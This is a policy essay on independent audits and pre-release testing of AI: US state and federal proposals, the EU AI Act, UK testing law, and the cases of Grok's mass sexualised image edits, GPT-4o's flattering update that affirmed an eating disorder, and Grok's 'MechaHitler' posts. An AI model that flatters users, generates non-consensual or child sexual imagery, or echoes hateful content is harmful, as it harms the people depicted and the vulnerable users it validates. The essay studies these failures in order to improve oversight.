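California came close to requiring audits in 2025. Amendments to SB 53, its law on the safety of the most capable models, would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed delaying the requirement to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law did not require audits, and the committee noted in July 2026 that California had still not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI.

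Illinois's SB 315 now requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, update it annually, and release a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model. The law doesn't require them to wait for the state's approval before deploying.

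A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models. A developer may release several models between audits, and an auditor who arrives in March can check how the company tested a model released in October but can't influence its launch. The auditor can still compare what the company promised in its framework with what it did for each release, though this works only if the company keeps honest records.

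Auditing companies against documents they wrote themselves, as the SB 53 amendments would have done, also risks rewarding weak promises. A news site that promised to have an editor read one crime story in ten could pass by doing so, while a site that promised to have an editor read all of them and managed 95% would fail, although its readers would be much better protected.

Virginia has not gone as far. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study and recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, and lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027.

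### The White House accord

The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to their models and disclaims any licensing requirement. A draft federal bill would use licensed verifiers. Licensing them would control who may assess an AI company, but would not itself require the company to get permission for each model.

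On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which absorbed xAI. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether those controls work. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball calls the accord a continuation of self-regulation.

The companies later agreed that each should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the dates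 is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

The accord also does not define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it omits the necessary qualifications, what independence requires, and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the criticism is correct. One signatory could hire a team to spend months examining its controls, another could pay for a short review of a few policies, and both could announce that they had kept the commitment.

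Desai gives the example of an auditor that reviews controls it helped to design. Another danger is that an audit covers only a few safeguards and customers mistake its approval for approval of the whole system.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants much stronger rules. In June 2026 he compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that fails high safety standards. Under his proposal, which the California committee quotes in detail, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that speeds up AI research and so makes the other three worse.

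Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. If a model were much stronger than its predecessor, its developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

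This plan is much closer to pre-market approval than the laws California and Illinois passed. It also moves the check earlier, because a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before any customer sees it, and certifying published tools would not cover that use.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the industry they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic can afford evaluators that a smaller rival could not, and investors may prefer companies that already know how to pass the tests.

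The objection is weaker than it looks for a rule with a high computing threshold. A start-up that builds an article generator on somebody else's model would fall below the threshold, and the companies above it already spend enormous sums on training. The objection is stronger when applied to who writes the tests. Large developers know most about frontier models, so a government will probably ask them for help, and they may recommend tests that their own models pass. Chinese AI companies helped to draft the standard for their country's filings, and California's working groups must include engineers from AI companies. This doesn't prove capture, but it is a good reason to let outsiders see and challenge the draft tests.

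The charge against Amodei's plan also applies to doing nothing, since each large developer has even more say over its own standards under the voluntary accord. OpenAI said publicly that it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, but it welcomed the California laws as a step in the right direction. A single national rule would be cheaper for OpenAI than fifty state ones, but that isn't a reason to reject it.

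New York State took another approach in November 2026, setting out a plan to test models itself. Public testers don't depend on the companies they test for business, which removes the main weakness of paid audits. But they could develop a backlog, as the English building regulator did.

### Catastrophes, and ordinary false articles

Most of these measures concern disasters rather than the content that AI tools publish every day.

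| Measure | Who must act | Main subject of the check | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers using covered hiring tools | Differences in selection by sex and race | July 2023 |
| SB 813, California | The state agency; no company has to buy an audit | Auditors' competence and independence | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405, California | Anyone who sells AI audits | Registration and conduct of auditors | Signed September 2026 |
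| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier developers | Safety procedures, especially for catastrophic risk | Audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal safety controls | Auditors hired by end of 2026 |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier developers, if it becomes law | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | No date |

An auditor under SB 315 might examine the developer of the model inside our article generator and spend weeks on whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, without ever testing it on a police log. Even if the auditor did the job properly, the site could still accuse the shopkeeper of fraud. SB 813 defines AI broadly enough to cover the generator itself, so the site could hire an IVO to test it, but is not required to.

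Lawmakers have decent reasons to concentrate on catastrophes. No company could pay for the damage from a serious biological attack, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent, whereas a solvent publisher can compensate a shopkeeper harmed by a false article. Only a few companies build frontier models, which makes yearly audits practical. A test for whether a model helps make weapons is also easier to defend against a free speech challenge than a test for whether its articles are true.

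The focus leaves out harms between the two, such as wrong advice that costs thousands of readers a little money each. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The second is a real danger if a company advertises a clean audit of catastrophic risk to customers who are mainly worried about accuracy.

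A wider kind of audit came closest to a vote over children's use of chatbots. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, backed a California ballot proposal that included independent child-safety audits of AI products. Auditors would have had to examine what a chatbot does in ordinary conversations with young users, which is much closer to inspecting published content than a weapons test is. In July the Assembly committee noted that California had no audit requirement in force, though some bills on independent audits were still pending. SB 813 and AB 1405, which followed in September, do not require companies to undergo such audits.

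### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor who can only use a tool as a customer does will miss a lot. The California committee points out that anyone can check whether a calculator adds two numbers correctly, but outsiders can hardly work out how college admissions software weighs essays against grades. A customer who counts errors in a language model's answers still cannot learn whether the company knew about them before release.

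Anthropic's proposed rules, which the committee also summarises, would give evaluators fuller access: the unredacted version of the company's latest risk report, the company's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. Evaluators would then publish a review covering the quality of the report's reasoning, whether its redactions were appropriate, and any disagreement with its main claims. They would have to keep confidential information secret but would otherwise be mostly free to publish. This includes describing how the company had treated them, which matters because a company can weaken an audit by answering slowly.

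An auditor of a frontier developer has to examine the company's public products and also how it trains, stores and uses its models. The company may have a more capable model that only its staff use, or give different safeguards to different customers.

Because audits can differ so much in depth, researchers have proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. If a company had to publish the level along with the result, it would be harder for it to present a brief review as a thorough one.

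The higher levels matter because an AI auditor who accepts a developer's test results without rerunning any could be deceived as easily as the certifiers of Kingspan's insulation were. To catch a deliberate substitution, the auditor would have to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, and keep checking after the report is finished.

Less ambitious audits can still be useful for ordinary tools. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a kit with four parts: a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each of those people, a rubric that grades both the process and its results, and a report template. At the news site, the assessor might separately ask the editor and the person who wrote the generator's instructions whether anyone had tried those instructions on confusing police logs. It is important to grade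 the results as well as the process because doing so could prevent a misleading score like the one at Jensen Farms.

According to Desai, the American accountants' professional body (AICPA) and a company called AIUC now offer a joint service that combines SOC 2, a standard examination of a firm's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. That schedule suits software better than the yearly interval in the New York and Illinois laws, but a model can still change several times between tests.

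Better access won't solve the measurement problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. It is also hard to predict how people will use a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. Even if a law requires a company to open its files, researchers may not have a good test ready by 2028.

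### The $400,000 inquiry

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, investigated. Stan reported that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free, and that METR worked with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

The $400,000 covered only the use of AI models, so staff time would be extra. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford this, but a small non-profit might not be able to investigate at that cost. The same amount would pay for a $5,000 inspection of each of 80 local news sites.

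OpenAI, the company under investigation, could have limited METR's inquiry by offering fewer free credits. That is not evidence that METR softened its findings. METR may have had no other way to do the work at that scale, and OpenAI's help is better than a refusal. Using a related model raises a separate problem, because it may share the faults of the model under investigation and miss the same things.

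Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that assessors are often small organisations and easily come to depend on money from the companies they evaluate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers would no longer choose their own.

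A modest levy could pay for this. If the six companies in the White House accord each contributed $2 million a year, the fund would cover the computing costs of 30 inquiries the size of METR's. Deciding who controls the money would be harder, because a board full of company representatives would indirectly recreate the problem.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on frontier AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. It says that evaluators should disclose their conflicts of interest and control what they publish, and that AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find. The letter also asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder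 for a company to rely on one friendly auditor.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's more detailed independence standard, AEF-1, has large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs at an AI company, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators also know that a company can decline to invite them back.

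Gaps in the conflict rules show that bias could enter the evaluations, but not that it did, so the evidence doesn't establish Bak-Coleman's conclusion that the evaluations are clearly captured. Several of the gaps would be easy to close, for instance with a waiting period before evaluators may take jobs at companies they have assessed. Evaluators' fear of losing future access is harder to remove while companies decide whether to grant it. A law that gave qualified evaluators a right to return would help, as would a regulator that chose which of them get access.

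## European marking rules and the Grok image scandal

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some AI products, such as those used in hiring and border control, to pass a formal check before sale. A company can release an ordinary text or image generator in Europe without anyone's approval, as long as it marks the output as AI-generated.

### How the AI Act sorts systems

The Act sorts AI systems mostly by what people use them for. A system can fall into more than one group.

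| Group | Examples | What the maker must do before sale | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; tools for making sexual images of people without their consent | Not sell it | February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the newest bans |
| High-risk by use (Annex III) | Hiring, exam marking, border control, face recognition | Conformity assessment, usually by the maker itself | 2 December 2027 |
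| High-risk as part of a regulated product (Annex I) | Safety components of lifts and toys | Conformity assessment under the rules for that product | 2 August 2028 |
| Subject to transparency duties | Chatbots, text and image generators | Build in marks and notices | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from older generators |

The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes that law as in force by late July. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the delay leaves time to finish the technical standards that makers are supposed to follow.

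Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises Annex III as a list of fields that includes employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Publishing is not on the list, so our local news site's article generator needs no conformity assessment, even by its own maker. A generator sold to sway voters would count as high-risk, because the annex includes systems intended to influence elections. If the news site adapted its chatbot to rank applicants for a reporting job, the Act would treat the site as the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a maker's duties, even if the site had not intended this.

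### Self-assessment and notified bodies

A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Act allows two ways to carry out the assessment.

Under the first procedure, called internal control, the maker assesses itself. It checks its quality management system and technical file against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which also appears on European toys and kettles. No outsider has to read the file before the system goes on sale.

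The second route goes through a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The maker applies to a notified body of its choice, which reviews the quality system and the technical file. The body can also examine the training data, and may run its own tests if the maker's are unconvincing. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate and audits the maker periodically. Certificates for Annex III systems last at most four years.

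Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones ever need a notified body. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. Their makers can do the assessment themselves if they have fully applied the official European standards, but they need a notified body if those standards don't exist or they have followed only part of them. Products under Annex I follow their own sector's rules, many of which already require an outside assessor. European medical device law would usually require a notified body for an insulin app like UpDoc anyway.

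The Act's preamble justifies this light use of outsiders on the grounds that professional certifiers are experienced in product safety and AI carries different risks. It therefore limits third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". The worry is reasonable, given how easily certifiers misjudged Kingspan's insulation. But the result contrasts oddly with New York, where an employer must have its hiring software independently audited but faces no penalty if it fails. Europe will set real requirements for the same software but let its maker decide whether it meets them.

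Another problem is that makers pick and pay their own notified bodies. National authorities supervise these bodies and can withdraw their designation, but the Act does not include the random assignment or repeat tests used in the Gujarat experiment.

### When a change needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after sale that the maker did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

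The maker of a program that ranks job applications might write in the original file that it will retrain the program every month on recent applications and release each new version only if it passes certain accuracy tests. Each version that passes is a planned change and needs no new assessment. The program does need one if the maker later sells it for choosing whom to dismiss, because its purpose has changed, or if an unplanned switch to another model makes the accuracy figures in the file untrue.

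This is close to the American change plan for medical devices, except that the FDA must agree to the plan in advance. A European maker on the self-assessment route writes and approves its own plan, and judges whether a later change falls within it. A maker with a notified body's certificate must tell the body before making any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment.

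The rules also generally exempt a high-risk system already on the market when they take effect, until its maker significantly changes the design. A company with a mediocre hiring program therefore has a reason to sell it before December 2027 and then improve it as little as possible.

### Marks instead of certificates

Article 50 of the AI Act sets transparency rules for generative AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, makers of generators must make their tools add machine-readable marks to generated content, and anyone who uses a generator to make a deepfake must label it.

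Under a special rule for text, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. If our news site operated in Ireland, it would need a notice only on articles its editor had not read. The fraud story would probably have carried a notice that AI wrote it, which might have made readers a little more sceptical of the false accusation against the shopkeeper. But the site would not have needed the notice if the editor had read the draft in a hurry and missed the error.

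Generators on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, and newer ones have needed them from the start, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Act requires marks to be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible, which tells an engineer very little. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, whose final version came out on 10 June 2026 (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)). As Faegre Drinker (2026) summarises it, the code generally asks makers for several layers of marking. Drafts of the code described these techniques:

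- Signed metadata, which is a record of origin attached to the file. It can hold a lot of information, but a screenshot leaves it behind.
- An imperceptible watermark in the content itself, such as tiny changes to pixels. It can survive a screenshot, though heavy editing may destroy it.
- Fingerprinting or logging, in which the maker keeps a record of each output and compares disputed files with it later. Nobody can strip this from the file, but it works only if the maker keeps the records and answers queries.

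The marking layers compensate for one another's weaknesses better in images than in text. A model can watermark text by slightly favouring certain words, but a 60-word police report gives it few chances to do so, and an editor's rewrite may remove the pattern. Text also loses its metadata when someone copies it from a web page into an email.

In *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026), the European Commission promised to publish a list of signatories in July 2026 and to focus enforcement against them on whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign must still mark its output and show in some other way that its marking method is good enough.

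China has required labels since September 2025, in addition to its filing procedure. Europe requires marking without any filing, which seems right for this duty. An official can generate a hundred images at any time and check whether a detector finds the marks, so inspecting the tool before launch would add little. The check doesn't require the official to judge what the images show, so a properly marked image can still be defamatory or show a real person naked.

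### Outside evaluators for the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with their own code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers who sign the chapter agree to test such a model themselves and also have qualified, independent evaluators test it. They may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

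The developer chooses the evaluators, who can't veto a release. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. xAI, the company behind Grok, signed this chapter in 2025 but declined those on transparency and copyright. An evaluator could have tested Grok for all four risks that December without testing its photo editing.

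### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own app and website. It also has an account on X, the social network Musk also owns. A user could reply to anyone's photograph on X with a short instruction, and the Grok account would publicly post an edited version.

In late December, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress the people in photographs. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes images that placed children in sexualised positions and sometimes showed them being physically harmed. Users worked from ordinary photographs that the victims or other people had posted, not from intimate pictures the victims had sent to someone.

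Vergnolle writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days, and scaled up the result. The estimate implies that about 100 images in the sample appeared to show sexualised children, so sampling error alone could put the total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group also judged the images by appearance, so some may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

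The same study put the total number of sexualised images at about 3 million. The New York Times, counting only images of women over nine days, estimated at least 1.8 million, or 200,000 a day. The estimates differ mostly because of definitions, such as whether a woman in a bikini counts, and neither estimate measures how many of the people pictured had consented.

xAI first limited image requests to the Grok account on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but let the rest carry on. By 15 January X had told Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that it had taken measures to stop the account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom (2026)). The measures were incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok found that it still produced sexualised images on request, even when they told it that the person had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog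 warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recounts.

Internal documents cited by Vergnolle suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

### What the regulators did

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to have a site blocked, but it can't order a product recall.

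Ofcom's investigation covers only the social network X. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act regulates services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. The law does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time and does none of these things. Ofcom therefore could investigate X for spreading images from the Grok account, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, even though the same person could make the same picture in either place. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation that month, which includes xAI and how it developed Grok.

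In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested Grok on X using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*). An inspector could have run the same kind of test before release.

By 14 October Ofcom had still not decided whether there were grounds for a provisional finding against X. It had found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, but this fault had little to do with Grok, and X had fixed it. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom said the case would now focus on illegal content and promised another update before the end of the year.

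The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and still had not decided it in early December.

A fair investigation takes time, but the threat of a penalty may have helped long before any ruling, since X changed Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact. It is hard to know why X acted, because public anger was also intense and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. Most of the damage was done in the first two weeks, however, and a fine paid to a regulator a year later does little for the victims.

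### Would a test have caught it?

A test before release would almost certainly have caught Grok's fault, because it was common, unlike the article generator's false accusation, which was rare and therefore hard to find in advance. A tester could take photographs of adult volunteers who have agreed to the test and give the tool 50 instructions to undress them. Even if the tool obeyed only one time in ten, the tester would have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one failure. The test would take a day.

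The tester would have needed to try the version of Grok on X. Testing the app alone would have shown that Grok could undress people in images, but not that it would publish the result under the victim's own post. According to Vergnolle, xAI offers Grok in three variants, so a certificate for "Grok" would have to name the ones it covered.

It is less clear that a test would have changed anything. In 2025 xAI had launched a "spicy" mode for its image and video tool, so it presumably already knew that Grok could produce sexual pictures. Vergnolle thinks the company removed its safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If that is right, a confidential report to xAI's management would have achieved little. Someone would have needed the power to block the feature until it passed the test, or at least to publish the result.

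No European or British rule in force that December required outside testing. The AI Act's high-risk rules did not yet apply, and they would not have covered an image generator anyway. The duties to mark AI-generated images had not started either. The victims already knew the pictures were fake, which is all a mark would have confirmed.

The closest thing to pre-market approval was X's duty to assess its own risks. Under the Digital Services Act, a very large platform must assess the risks of its service every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Britain's Online Safety Act requires a new assessment before a significant change. Outside auditors check very large platforms' compliance with the European law once a year, but the platforms hire them, and they don't approve features in advance.

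X had published three annual risk reports, and none of them assessed Grok. One described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission has not ruled on this, but her reading looks right for Grok's account on X, which posted pictures there like any other user. A self-assessment is of little use if the company also chooses what to leave out. New York employers could avoid hiring audits in much the same way.

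China's filing standard would at least have required the provider to write test questions on pornography and the unauthorised use of a person's likeness. But because the standard combines all risks into one score, a generator could get all of those questions wrong and still pass, so the separate refusal test would have to catch the fault. A generator should fail if it complies with even one request to undress a child in an image.

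### The ban on nudification tools

In response, the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban, which is part of the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. The version negotiators agreed in May covers tools made to generate such material and tools sold "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

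The second part matters more for a general tool like Grok, whose maker can always say it was built for other things. It also makes testing hard to avoid, because a company can't seriously claim that its safeguards are reasonable if it has never tried to get past them. A maker who skips the test risks a heavy fine. But nobody checks the safeguards before launch, and courts or regulators will have to decide what "reasonable" means. Even a filter that blocks 99% of attempts may not be reasonable, since 10,000 people would succeed if a million tried it in a week.

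Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the old one. The criticism is partly fair, since the platform law already covered the version of Grok on X. But the new ban also covers small undressing apps with no social network attached, which the platform law does not.

### Britain's authorised testers

Tests with adult volunteers do not show whether a tool that refuses to undress adults would still sexualise a child if the request were worded differently. A tester who makes that request creates an illegal image if the tool complies. British law bans making such images, whether with a camera or a computer, and it had no general exception for safety testing. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that companies were legally blocked from testing for this material, or faced significant legal risk if they did, so developers could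 not check whether their safeguards worked. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, raises the same problem in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025).

The law was therefore discouraging people who wanted to prevent the crime, while offenders ignored it. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to fix this by letting ministers create a legal defence for people they have authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. This material includes child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without consent.

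The government has said it may authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). It could also authorise its own officials. An authorisation can come with conditions and a fee. Ministers can suspend or withdraw it, and breaking the conditions can be made a crime punishable by a fine. These controls are necessary because an authorised tester may end up with many illegal images and the instructions that produced them.

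Section 111 took effect on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to act. A tester has no new protection until ministers make regulations, both Houses of Parliament approve them, and the tester receives an authorisation. Parliament doesn't vote on individual authorisations.

Testing is also voluntary, and sections 111 and 112 give nobody the power to stop the release of a model that fails. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The charity has a good point, because the developers most likely to volunteer are those already trying to prevent abuse. The wording does not require a developer's consent, so an authorised charity could presumably test a public tool without its maker's agreement, but it would need the maker to give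 it access to an unreleased one.

The same Act creates a crime of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to produce child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The official text still lists the offence as not yet in force. It targets offenders who retrain ordinary models on abuse images and sell the retrained models. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (UK government, 2026), says the offence will not punish AI developers when others misuse their models. It would therefore probably not cover a general image tool with weak safeguards, the kind of tool for which compulsory testing would add most.

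British ministers are considering wider regulation of chatbots but have resisted compulsory testing. In December 2026 the government opened a consultation on bringing more chatbots under the online safety law (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026)), which could close the gap that left the standalone Grok outside Ofcom's reach. The same week, Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Reynolds warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

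The risk that developers will leave the British market is a serious concern about a long and expensive review of every frontier model. It is much less convincing as an objection to a one-day test of whether an image tool will edit a picture of a child to remove their clothes. If a developer left the market rather than take that test, ministers would have reason to doubt that its tool was safe.

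## Generators that change after they are inspected

An image tool that passes a test on Monday can fail it on Tuesday if its maker changes it overnight. In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok both began giving faulty responses after such changes. OpenAI had tested its new version before release. xAI had changed other parts of its chatbot but not the model.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used, that was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release: automated tests, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said its behaviour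 "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the trial users' reaction.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version of ChatGPT was too agreeable. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

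By Sunday OpenAI knew it had a problem. It edited the model's instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but did harm in combination. One rewarded the model during training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. Together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's public guidelines already discouraged flattery, but its release process had no test for it.

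An outside inspector would probably have approved the update too, unless the published code included a test for flattery. The experts' unease was the best warning anyone had. OpenAI has since promised to let such judgments block a launch. A company can do this more easily than a public authority, which would have to defend its refusal against an applicant with good test results. Under a strict permit system, OpenAI's Sunday-night repair would also have had to wait for approval unless there was an exception for emergencies.

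### Sixteen hours of Grok

On 7 July 2025, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, xAI updated some of the code around the Grok account on X. The update accidentally added old instructions to the ones the model received with each post. They included a description of Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people and an instruction to match the tone and context of the post it was answering.

After an update, Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without anyone prompting it to use Nazi references. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an instruction about tone had led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the account off.

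The same week, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported a separate edit that told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased. A few days later, xAI found that when someone asked Grok 4 what it thought, it would search for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. The company changed the instructions again to stop this (Willison, 2025).

A certificate for Grok's underlying model would have stayed accurate throughout those 16 hours. A duty to report changes would not have helped much either, because xAI did not know it had added the instructions. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count three incidents that year in which altered instructions reached Grok's users on X. xAI blamed the other two on rogue employees, who presumably would not have reported their changes.

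### What can change, and who controls it

Suppose our local news site rents its model from a large developer. Its article generator then has at least seven parts that can change.

| Part | Who controls it | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer | Further training |
| Serving software and numerical precision | Developer or hosting company | Rounding the weights so that the model is cheaper to run |
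| Routing | Developer or hosting company | Sending requests to a smaller model at busy times |
| Thinking time | Developer, though customers can often choose a level | Shortening the default to give faster answers |
| Built-in instructions and safety filters | Developer or hosting company | Blocking descriptions of violent crime |
| The site's own instructions and filters | News site | Asking for livelier openings |
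| Data sources | The site chooses them, but police and councils write them | A new layout for the police log |

The site fully controls only one of these parts, and it may not learn of changes to the others. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings and unintentionally lowered a third, Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February, 25 days later, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

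A model can change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* (2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" had referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek documented these changes, unlike Kingspan when it changed K15. The same model can also behave differently at different hosts. For instance, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not have.

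Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their models over the internet. Seven published safety measurements, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the version customers were using was the one in the safety report. Six of the nine also had contract terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, so a certifier might need the developer's permission to repeat its own test. One rater scored the companies from public documents, so some may have better controls that outsiders can't see.

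### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a generator makes a serious error in a share *p* of its drafts. The chance that *n* independent test drafts are all clean is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

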